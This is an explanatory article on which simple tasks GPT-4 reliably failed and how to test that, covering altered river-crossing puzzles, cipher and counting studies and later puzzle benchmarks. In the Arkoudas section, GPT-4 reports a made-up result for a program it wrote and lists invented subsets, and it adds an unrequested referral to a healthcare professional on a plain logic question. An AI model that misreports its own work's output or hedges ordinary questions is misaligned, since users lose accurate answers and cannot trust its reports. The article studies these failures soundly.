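# Finding the tasks GPT-4 reliably fails: what users' reports show about its limits and when to trust it

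## GPT-4 and what it means to fail reliably

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program that reads text and produces, piece by piece, the words that are likely to follow. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further so that those words would usually form a useful reply. GPT-4 outscored earlier language models on nearly every standard test. In the months that followed, programmers, researchers and writers looked for simple tasks that it got wrong however they worded the request. Some wanted evidence about what language models could ever do, and others wanted to know which of GPT-4's answers to check.

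Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus used GPT-4 by typing into a chat window on a website. Developers used the programming interface, or API, which let their own software send text to the model and receive a reply. The API began with a waiting list, and according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023), OpenAI opened it to all existing paying customers on 6 July. The method of access matters for testing because API users could choose a dated version of the model and control the randomness of its output, while chat users could do neither. In both cases, the prompt was the text the user sent, including any instructions and worked examples.

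OpenAI explained in its release announcement, *GPT-4*, that the name "gpt-4" would point to whichever version it currently recommended, and that developers who wanted to keep using the March model should request its snapshot, or dated version, gpt-4-0314. A June snapshot, gpt-4-0613, followed. Two people who reported that "GPT-4" failed a puzzle, one in April and one in August, may therefore have tested different models. The March version had a training cut-off of September 2021, so it had little information about later events, and it could take in 8,192 tokens at once, roughly a dozen pages.

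### One token at a time

The model's input and output consist entirely of tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words or parts of words. To produce a reply, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In *GPT-3*, a long 2020 guide to an earlier OpenAI model, Gwern put that model's vocabulary at about 51,000 tokens.

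A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. Near zero, it picks the most probable token almost every time. At higher values it often picks less probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. This variation suits fiction but harms arithmetic. The model can also get a question about letters or rhyme wrong just because a word reaches it as a single token, which doesn't show the word's letters.

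GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, so it sends each token through the same fixed stack of layers however hard the question is. Suppose someone swaps five cups around on a table, two at a time, and asks for their final order. With a handful of swaps, the stack may be deep enough for the model to work out the order before it writes the first word of its answer, but with hundreds it probably isn't. If the model instead writes down the order after each swap, it can read that line when it produces the next one, which makes each step easy.

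Theorists have worked out how much writing intermediate steps helps. Transformers that answer at once can solve only problems within reach of constant-depth circuits, a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this excludes following an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device that updates its state as it reads each symbol) through an input of any length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of writing intermediate tokens first depends on how many the model can write. If their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, little changes. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can follow any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. *Chain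 of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds experiments in which written steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks like cup-swapping, especially for transformers with few layers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) estimates that the number of steps needed for simple tasks grows in proportion to the length of the input or the output.

These theorems concern idealised transformers and inputs that grow without limit, so they do not prove that GPT-4 had to fail any particular short puzzle, or that it had learned to write the right steps when it had room to. They do explain why testers cared so much about chain of thought, the intermediate working a model writes before its final answer. GPT-4 and its rivals of 2023 and 2024 did not reason at length unless a prompt led them to, so a request for "just the answer" could take away computation the task needed.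 Reasoning models, common since late 2024, write long working because their makers trained them to.

### High marks and easy mistakes

What set people searching was a mismatch in OpenAI's own figures. The company put GPT-4 through exams written for humans and published the results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A selection:

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human test-takers |
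|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 of 150 | 99th to 100th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 60 of 150 | 45th to 66th |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 (the same contest for younger pupils) | 30 of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

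The bar exam result made the news, partly because GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the 10th percentile. GPT-4's result on the AMC 10, at the bottom of the table, is odder. It scored 30 points, the average for a pupil guessing at random on 25 questions with five options each, but 60 on the version for older pupils. Some of that gap may be luck, since OpenAI ran each final multiple-choice exam only once. Without image input, the scores were closer, at 36 and 48.

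OpenAI acknowledged in the report that GPT-4 made "simple reasoning errors which do not seem to comport with competence" in so many fields, and that it could be confidently wrong. When the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the release, he warned that GPT-4 was still flawed and seemed more impressive at first than after longer use (AIwire, *GPT-4 Has Arrived*, 2023). OpenAI also published Evals, a software framework for testing models, and invited the public to submit failures. It included ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong as a sample.

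One much-repeated example came from Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who had tested the model and called it intelligent in a talk at MIT. His team gave GPT-4 the equation 7\*4 + 8\*8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The solution is to change the 4 to a 6, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. When asked for a poem whose last line reversed its first, it wrote a sensible first line that made no sense when reversed at the end.

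Cal Newport, a writer on technology, retold both examples in 2024. He argued that the tasks require looking ahead, which language models will never be able to do because their architecture is static and runs in one direction without a loop. A commenter under his post objected that there is a loop, because each new token goes back into the input, so the model can write a plan and then follow it. The commenter was right about the architecture, as the theorems about written steps show more exactly. Two failed puzzles could not settle the separate question of whether GPT-4 planned *well*.

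### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Bubeck's equation is a good specimen, because at least four things could lie behind an error on it, and they call for different responses.

The model may be unable to do the task, in which case it would fail however the prompt was worded, however much working it wrote out and however many attempts it made. This is what people usually mean by "GPT-4 can't do X", and it is the hardest of the four explanations to establish.

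The model may also have an ability that the prompt doesn't bring out. Getting a model's best performance, by prompting or other means, is called elicitation, and it can change results a great deal. In an example Gwern gives, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. For the equation, an obvious second prompt would ask the model to work out first how much the total must rise (by 14), and then how changing each number affects it. Raising the 4 by one adds 7, so raising it by two gives the required 14.

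The failure could also be due to chance. If a model solves the equation on two runs in five, it will look incompetent to someone who asks once and gets a wrong answer. That wrong answer shows that relying on a single response is unsafe, but not that the model can't do the task.

Lastly, the fault may lie with the question or the grading. Replacing the 7 with 10.5 also gives 106, but anyone who reads "one number" as "one whole number" will accept only the 6, and a grader using an answer key would mark 10.5 wrong. Such slips are common even in careful work. OpenAI found that a bug had been cutting off replies on the two mathematics contests, so it fixed the bug and ran them again. When it tested models that could not take images, it replaced each picture with a meaningless file name. On the statistics exam, a common "failure" was the sensible reply that no graph had been provided, which earned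 no marks.

A *reliable failure* here means a success rate near zero over repeated tries and fresh instances of a task, under several serious prompts. Repeated tries guard against bad luck, and several prompts guard against one poor wording. Fresh instances, such as another equation with another target, show whether the failure came from a quirk of the original problem. None of these steps catches faulty grading, so somebody still has to read the replies. The rate need only be *near* zero because a model can get a right answer by chance. Finding a model's capability boundary, the line between what it does dependably and what it does not, takes the same care, and the result holds only for the conditions of the test. Later research found that this boundary does not follow human ideas of difficulty, a pattern known as the jagged frontier.

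### What one success proves

A success is stronger evidence about what GPT-4 can do than a failure. As Gwern wrote in a heading, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". If GPT-4 gives a correct answer that it could not have guessed, it is capable of giving that answer, however many times it failed before. A failure shows only that the prompt did not work on that run. Testers can try only a few of the endless possible prompts, so their failures cannot prove that no prompt works.

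Before GPT-4, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, collected questions that GPT-3 failed. They used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model and gave players little control over the settings. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, and Gwern reports that it solved half of them. It failed the other half under both setups, which made those failures better evidence of its limits.

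A success has to meet some conditions too. Someone must check the answer, the prompt must not give it away, and it must be hard to guess, which rules out most yes-or-no questions. For the equation, suppose a guesser picks one of the four numbers and replaces it with a whole number from 1 to 20. Only one of the 80 possible guesses is right, so succeeding on a single try is impressive. But a guesser who gets 100 tries has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, so a screenshot of a right answer means little unless we know how many wrong ones came before it. A model may also repeat a famous puzzle's solution from its training text. The simplest remedy for both problems is to try the successful prompt on new instances.

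Despite this asymmetry, failures can be evidence that a model cannot do a task, provided that they come from varied attempts and somebody looks at how the model fails. A defender can always say that a better prompt exists, but Gwern accepted such excuses only up to a point. He listed four usual causes of error in GPT-3: too little room for text, poor prompts, the token encoding and unlucky sampling. Once a tester had ruled these out, he was willing to consider that the model could not do the task. He also gave an example of stronger negative evidence. When asked whether a string of digits had odd or even parity, GPT-3 gave its two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities, however many worked examples he added. A model with a hidden grasp of the task should lean at least slightly towards the right answer.

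Many users, such as an accountant who types a question once, need to know how often GPT-4 correctly answers that kind of question when it's worded their way, not how well it does with the best possible prompt. If only an expert's prompt gets correct answers, the accountant should treat GPT-4 as lacking the ability.

### How many tries are enough

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If we call a run of failures surprising when it would happen less than 5% of the time, the largest *p* for which *n* straight failures would not be surprising is the one that makes (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05. This gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is about 26% for ten tries.

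| Number of tries | Highest success rate compatible with failing every one (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |

Ten straight failures may feel like a thorough test to the user, but they are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. As the right-hand column shows, ten tries are usually enough to reveal a middling ability, since a model that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. Ten tries often miss rarer abilities. At a true success rate of 5%, all ten fail about 60% of the time. A single success is also little evidence of how dependable the model is, because one right answer in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.25% and about 45%.

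These calculations assume independent tries, and testers can easily break that assumption. A commenter under the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that the model becomes deterministic at temperature 0. If its most probable continuation is wrong, it will give the same wrong answer every time, so a hundred runs provide no more information than one. This happens even where sampling randomly and then choosing the most probable complete reply would nearly always find the right answer. Tries in the same chat aren't independent either, because the model's earlier wrong answers become part of the prompt. Even many independent tries on a single puzzle measure only the success rate on that puzzle, so a tester needs many equations to draw conclusions about equations in general.

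### What a failure report must state

Testers should first record the model snapshot, or at least the date and where they used GPT-4 if they worked in the chat window. They should then record the settings, mainly temperature and any limit on reply length. The snapshot matters because the name "GPT-4" can cover several versions. OpenAI's exam table mixes at least three, though the column heading doesn't show this. OpenAI used a version from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, one from 23 February 2023 for written answers and one from December 2022 for the biology olympiad.

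Reports need to include the full prompts, the number of tries, and the successes as well as the failures. Ernest Davis did this in a later test of GPT-3, where the model was supposed to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions. He described his prompt, printed every example he ran with it and stated that he had not picked them. He also ran some of the questions with another person's prompt, which did not offer "I don't know" as a reply. With that prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had said "I don't know" under his own. Results from only one of the prompts would have given readers a different idea of what the model did when it lacked an answer.

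A report should also say how many fresh instances the tester tried and which tools the model had. The same model can fail a task without tools and succeed with a code interpreter, which lets it write and run programs while it answers. For example, GPT-4 could use one to try to solve Bubeck's equation with a few lines of code that test every replacement.

These details have become more valuable with time because nobody can fill them in afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the original March model, on 26 March 2026 and scheduled gpt-4-0613 and the later GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October. By 18 November, OpenAI no longer listed either of those two among its upcoming shutdowns. Nobody can now repeat the 2023 tests on the March model through OpenAI's standard interface, and the testers' records from the time are most of the remaining evidence.

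## Steve Newman's altered river-crossing puzzle

In an old puzzle, a traveller must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time. If left alone together, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. Steve Newman, who had written software for nearly fifty years but claimed no credentials in AI, reported in *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* (2023) that GPT-4 solved this puzzle when he tried it in early April 2023. He worded the puzzle from memory, so GPT-4 had probably never seen that exact text, though its training data must have included many other versions.

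He then opened a new chat and changed one rule, an idea he had seen elsewhere. Now the traveller couldn't leave the goat with the cabbage or the cabbage with the wolf, while the wolf and the goat could stay together. In the classic puzzle the goat belongs to both forbidden pairs, and here the cabbage does. Swapping the words "goat" and "cabbage" throughout turns one puzzle into the other, and does the same for the solutions:

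| Crossing | Cargo in the classic puzzle | Cargo in the altered puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, over | goat | cabbage |
| 2, back | none | none |
| 3, over | wolf | wolf |
| 4, back | goat | cabbage |
| 5, over | cabbage | goat |
| 6, back | none | none |
| 7, over | goat | cabbage |

In the altered puzzle, only the cabbage can go first, because taking the goat would leave the wolf with the cabbage, and taking the wolf would leave the goat with the cabbage.

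GPT-4 started by taking the goat across. When Newman objected, it immediately admitted the mistake but gave the same answer again. He then tried leading questions. GPT-4 again chose the goat as the first item to take, and correctly said that this left the wolf and the cabbage together on the original bank. When he asked whether the rules allowed this, it said they did, restated the rule against leaving the wolf with the cabbage, and then claimed, "There is no restriction on leaving the wolf and the cabbage together." It explained that a wolf is no threat to a cabbage. After Newman quoted the rule back, it apologised but began its next solution with the goat. Finally, he told it explicitly that this was not the classic puzzle and that starting with the goat broke a rule. GPT-4 then chose the wolf from the two remaining items.

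Newman thought a person would eventually have noticed they were confused, even without finding the solution, and he took GPT-4's persistence as strong evidence that it was not doing anything much like reasoning. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because each new reply followed a chat full of goat-first solutions. The first wrong answer is better evidence because it came from a fresh chat, with no earlier solutions to influence it.

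### What the made-up names showed

For a last test, Newman opened another chat and called the three items a bleem, a fleem and a gleem. GPT-4 answered perfectly.

The renamed puzzle has the same boat, pattern of forbidden pairs and seven crossings. If the logic had been beyond GPT-4, it would have failed here too. Since it failed only when the puzzle mentioned a goat, the familiar words probably triggered a stored answer. Both attempts began in fresh chats, so earlier mistakes can't explain the difference. GPT-4 had the ability to solve the puzzle, but the first prompt did not bring it out, so the puzzle was not a reliable failure.

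The new names removed the link to the famous solution, but they also removed the conflict between the altered rules and the knowledge that wolves eat goats and ignore cabbages. GPT-4's remark about the harmless wolf suggests that this knowledge contributed to its mistake. Replacing the wolf with a rabbit would separate the two causes. Rabbits and goats both eat cabbage, so the altered rules would make sense, and a model that still took the goat first could only be following the old solution.

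GPT-4 may have succeeded without working out the crossings from scratch. Newman thought it had recalled the classic solution and substituted the new names. To substitute them correctly, it still had to identify which item belonged to both forbidden pairs, the step it had skipped when that item was a cabbage.

### A prime number and a sum

Memorisation explains his other two failures less well. In one, he asked GPT-4 to pick three numbers that would form a prime when joined together, and to get it right first time. It chose 2, 3 and 7 and said 237 was prime. When he asked whether that was correct, it found that 237 is 3 × 79, apologised, and offered 2, 3 and 1, wrongly claiming that 231 (3 × 77) was prime.

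Newman designed the task to require planning, because a model that writes one token at a time must choose the prime before it writes the first digit. He reported that GPT-4 consistently got it wrong, but he gave no count, and two misses are weak evidence. Only 143 of the 900 three-digit numbers are prime, so someone choosing at random would miss twice in a row about 71% of the time. The false claim about 237 is more informative, since GPT-4 could factorise the number as soon as he questioned it. Asking for a three-digit prime first and its digits second would have shown whether planning was the problem.

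The other task was to add the number of letters in "Afghanistan" (11), the number of signs in the zodiac (12) and the number of people who have walked on the Moon (12). GPT-4 set out each part and correctly reached 35. In a new chat he asked for a single number with no working, and it answered 55. When he regenerated the reply, he got 43 and then 63. GPT-4 had the facts right in the first chat, and there was no familiar answer to lead it to 55, so the most likely cause is the loss of the written working, which lets a transformer do more computation.

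### How Newman chose his examples, and his thesis

Newman used ChatGPT in its GPT-4 mode, started each test in a fresh chat unless he stated otherwise, and posted the transcripts. He called his examples "cherry-picked very lightly or not at all". He generally needed one to three tries to illustrate a point, and between tries he revised the prompt rather than rerunning it until a bad answer came up. The results also seemed to hold when responses were regenerated. This method guards well against reporting a fluke, but his examples are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use, because revising a prompt until the model fails also selects for failures.

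Newman argued that GPT-4 mostly retrieves patterns. It has absorbed far more facts and patterns than any person, and it answers by blending several that suit the prompt, which is how it can write ten new jokes about butterflies. He thought people overrate it because its prose is polished and they mostly ask it routine questions. He expected it to struggle wherever it has no useful pattern to apply. Newman did not claim that human thought is fundamentally different, since he too solves problems with learned patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts.

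The thesis is hard to refute as he stated it. He counted the correct sum as a retrieved template too, so the thesis fits both successes and failures. A proper test requires predicting, before running the model, which of two equally difficult tasks it will get wrong.

### Predicting failures from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, made such predictions. Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it, and it takes up most of a language model's training. The argument starts from what that training rewards, which is finding the most probable continuation of a piece of internet text. Bayes' rule splits the probability of an answer into two factors:

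P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question. The second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. If a question has exactly one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never exact, so some wrong answers keep a little probability, and a common wrong answer can then score higher than a rare right one.

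GPT-4 showed this effect when McCoy and colleagues gave it a coded message about people whose names "were chanted for security reasons", and it decoded the phrase as "were changed for security reasons". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" was 100 times as common in such a sentence. Together, these odds favour "changed" by 5 to 1.

They predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is unlikely text and when the task itself is rare on the internet. They expected unlikely *inputs* to matter less. They tested five models on 11 tasks, using the June snapshot of GPT-4 at temperature 0. For the unlikely answers, they took sentences from news stories, replaced some of the words with improbable ones and shuffled the result. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, although the procedure for each task stayed the same:

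| Task | Accuracy when the answer is likely text | Accuracy when it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in the rot-13 cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Rot-13 is a shift cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but it is over a hundred times rarer in web text. Of the 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three most common (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% for each of the others. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations. Given a message about a doctor of humanities in a shift of 10, it returned Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This resembles taking the goat first in the river-crossing puzzle, because GPT-4 produced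 something well known when it could not carry out the procedure.

The same influence affected GPT-4's counting. McCoy and colleagues asked it to count the words in lists of up to 100. It could be right about a list of 30 words but wrong about a list of 29, because people write "30" far more often. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was in text (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

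These results support Newman's main point that familiarity affects GPT-4's accuracy even when difficulty stays the same, but they count against the extreme form of his thesis. GPT-4 correctly reversed 53% of the scrambled word lists, and it can't have retrieved those answers because nobody had written them down. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for a language model than others, not that it can't do them. They mostly used one plain prompt. When they asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences.

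The same team then tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of rarity without removing it. The model decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. It did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. Such high scores can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

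### People answer from habit too

People also give stock answers to questions they have not read properly. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical defence of taking claims about model minds seriously, uses this example to argue that errors of association do not show that other kinds of reasoning are absent, in people or in models. Newman had conceded much of this when he compared GPT-4 to a person on autopilot.

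GPT-4 even beat people at some trick questions. In 2023 Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new items for a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), 455 people gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. GPT-4 in ChatGPT never gave the tempting answer and answered 96% of the items correctly. An older GPT-3 model gave the tempting answer on 80%. However, psychologists devised this kind of question to trick people, and McCoy and colleagues had warned that tests designed for people can miss mistakes that only models make.

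Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, looked for such mistakes by removing the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. The models' wrong answers to the altered riddles nearly always relied on an invented trick.

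Memorization seems to be responsible. Given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete many of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

This does not quite answer the objection about habit. Fascendini and colleagues discarded the few human answers, eight out of 600, from people who already knew the riddle. Their participants mostly lacked the memorized answer that misled the models, and someone who had known the cowboy joke since childhood might well answer that the horse was called Sunday. The study also limited the models' reasoning by running them without their reasoning modes and asking for an answer with a one-sentence explanation.

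The objection therefore refutes the claim that a model which gets an altered puzzle wrong cannot reason at all. It is less reassuring to someone deciding which answers to check. People can usually guess which questions a colleague will get wrong, but they would least expect a mistake on a question with the difficulty taken out.

### Altered puzzles in 2025 and 2026

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) repeated Newman's experiment on a larger scale, including the renaming, in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took 97 famous puzzles and lightly edited each one to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 they can, because each purple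 one can meet a yellow one, turning them all maroon. For 64 of the easy versions, the team also moved the problem to a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans changing clubs.

| Model | Original puzzle (97) | Easy version (97) | Easy version (subset of 64) | Same 64 in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
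| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

GPT-4o, which succeeded GPT-4 in 2024, lost over 55 points when the puzzles became easier, while the reasoning model o3 lost 13. Every model tested did better in the new setting, just as GPT-4 had done with the bleem. Yet GPT-4o still missed almost half of these trivial problems when nothing in the wording recalled the original, so stored answers leave many of its errors unexplained.

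*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. A prompt that forbade memorised solutions and unstated assumptions raised the scores of five smaller open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points. But some of the marking is debatable. One variant has three ants on a triangle that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks how likely a collision is. The official answer is zero, because all the ants walk the same way. Models from three companies assumed, as many teachers would have, that the phrase was a slip and that each ant picked a direction at random, so they answered three-quarters.

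A more serious marking error affected *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of reasoning models that used a different river-crossing puzzle. The models failed whenever there were more than five pairs of travellers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that no solution exists for more than five pairs with a three-person boat, so the original test had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

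Models in 2026 still get altered versions of classic puzzles wrong, though some do so much less often than others. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. Across the paper's set of famous probability paradoxes, disguising the problem cut accuracy by over 20% on average, and models that did not write out their reasoning did worst. In the riddle study, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% over both kinds of riddle with its reasoning mode off, and its accuracy fell the least when the tricks were removed.

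Extra reasoning helps with some traps more than others. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that should be trivial for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Over ten runs of each question, GPT-4o averaged 39.7%, GPT-5.4 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking 80.3%. Thinking mode raised the scores of the two newer models by only about three points each. All eight models tested failed three of the questions on every run. Without a formal human comparison, it is hard to tell whether those failures reflect shared blind spots or faulty questions.

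The newest models also have trouble with puzzles that are simply hard. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles that people had written and posted with accepted answers. GPT-6.1 scored highest, at 74.8%, and 17 of the puzzles stumped all nine models. These failures provide little evidence about whether models repeat stored answers, because the puzzles are not disguised versions of famous ones.

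### Irrelevant details

Another way to alter a familiar problem is to add an irrelevant fact. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) did this to school arithmetic problems, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The team concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning, and critics of language models have cited the result ever since.

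A later test casts doubt on Apple's result. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in March 2026. Apple had not released the questions with added details, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945. At first they found a drop almost identical to Apple's. They then used GPT-5.5 to find and remove questions whose added details a sensible reader might think relevant, such as a note that officials had later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Only 117 questions remained, with details such as four of the boys in a group being siblings of some of the girls. On those, GPT-4o and two Claude models lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

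The testers used the GPT-4o snapshot that was current when Apple published, so progress in AI can't explain the recovery. The questions were largely at fault. Letting one language model decide which details would reasonably mislead another is somewhat circular, since it may throw out the details that fool models. But a second audit, by Claude, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still too small to detect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez, 2026) separately disputes the statistics behind Apple's conclusion.

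Large amounts of irrelevant material can still make models less accurate. Malek and colleagues generated arithmetic stories by computer and padded them with 60 irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that somebody enjoys sharing food. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in five tries. In stories with four irrelevant characters, the padding cut the success rate of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 from 65% to 25%, and o1's from 40% to 25%. With 20 problems in each condition, o1 solved three fewer, which could be chance, but R1 solved eight fewer.

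## Konstantine Arkoudas's 21 reasoning problems and the attempts to repeat them

Newman drew his conclusions from a handful of puzzles. Konstantine Arkoudas, who worked at Dyania Health and had co-written a textbook on proofs in computer science, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems and came to a harsher verdict. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, posted on 21 July 2023 and revised on 10 August, Arkoudas (2023) called the model "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite occasional flashes of brilliance. Yet in January 2023 he had described ChatGPT as a breakthrough and denied that such systems merely parrot their training text. He thought that theory couldn't settle whether a language model can reason, and that the only way to find out was to question a particular model and study its replies.

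### What he counted as reasoning

Arkoudas defined reasoning as the process of making arguments and, above all, justifying them. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion. The premises *entail* the conclusion if they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. He limited his test to deduction, in which the conclusion must follow with certainty, because only deduction has clear standards of right and wrong. He interpreted deduction broadly enough to include finding counterexamples. He also included calculation, since the result of a multiplication follows from the definition of multiplying.

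This definition explains why he disliked the standard benchmarks. Most of them ask multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which a computer can mark easily, but a model can choose the right option from statistical cues in the wording. Arkoudas wanted to see the right answer derived for the right reasons, so somebody had to read the derivation. He also worried about contamination, because the test questions may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI had checked its exam questions by searching the training data for three random 50-character stretches of each one, which would miss a reworded version of the same problem.

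Arkoudas therefore made up most of his problems, altered the well-known ones, read every explanation GPT-4 gave and questioned it about its mistakes. The easiest problems involve multiplying two numbers or telling left from right. Others involve scheduling tasks, seating five people in a row, colouring a network of points, solving a murder and proving statements in formal logic. The hardest is to prove that a small compiler, a program that translates expressions into machine commands, always gives the right result. He judged that GPT-4 solved none of the 21.

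### Three of the problems

One question needs almost no logic. Mable's heart rate was 75 beats per minute at 9 a.m., her blood pressure was 120/80 at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. Was she alive at noon? She was, since she was alive both before and after. GPT-4 answered that the readings showed she was alive when they were taken, but that more information was needed to be sure about noon. It added that such assessments were best left to a healthcare professional. It had treated noon as a separate medical question and left out the obvious, unstated premise that dead people do not come back to life.

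Another problem is to count the subsets of {2, 8, 6, 32, 22, 44, 28, 12, 18, 10, 14} that add up to 37. Every number in the set is even and no sum of even numbers is odd, so the answer is zero. GPT-4 wrote a short Python program to count the subsets and said that its output was 4. When Arkoudas asked to see the four, it listed {2, 8, 6, 12, 9}, {2, 8, 6, 21}, {2, 8, 27} and {2, 35}. These add up to 37, but each contains a number that isn't in the set. Through several rounds of apology and correction, GPT-4 kept including numbers that weren't in the set. It finally offered {8, 6, 10, 12}, {8, 6, 22} and {32, 6}, which use only numbers from the set but add up to 36, 36 and 38.

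GPT-4's first program was correct and returns 0 when run, but the model made up a different result. A code interpreter would have been enough to fix this mistake. Arkoudas was sceptical of tools as a general remedy, because deciding which tool to use and what input to give it takes planning, which is itself reasoning. He allowed that tools might help with toy problems that need only a single call, and this problem is of that kind.

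The third example takes more steps. Nancy's commute lasts 30 to 40 minutes and Tom's 40 to 50. Nancy left home between 8:10 and 8:20, and Tom reached work between 8:50 and 9:10. Nancy reached work within the 20 minutes after Tom left home. When did each arrive?

- Tom arrived by 9:10 after travelling for at least 40 minutes, so he left by 8:30.
- Nancy arrived within 20 minutes of his leaving, so by 8:50. She left no earlier than 8:10 and needed at least 30 minutes, so she arrived between 8:40 and 8:50.
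- Tom left at most 20 minutes before she arrived, so no earlier than 8:20. With a 40-minute journey, he arrived between 9:00 and 9:10.

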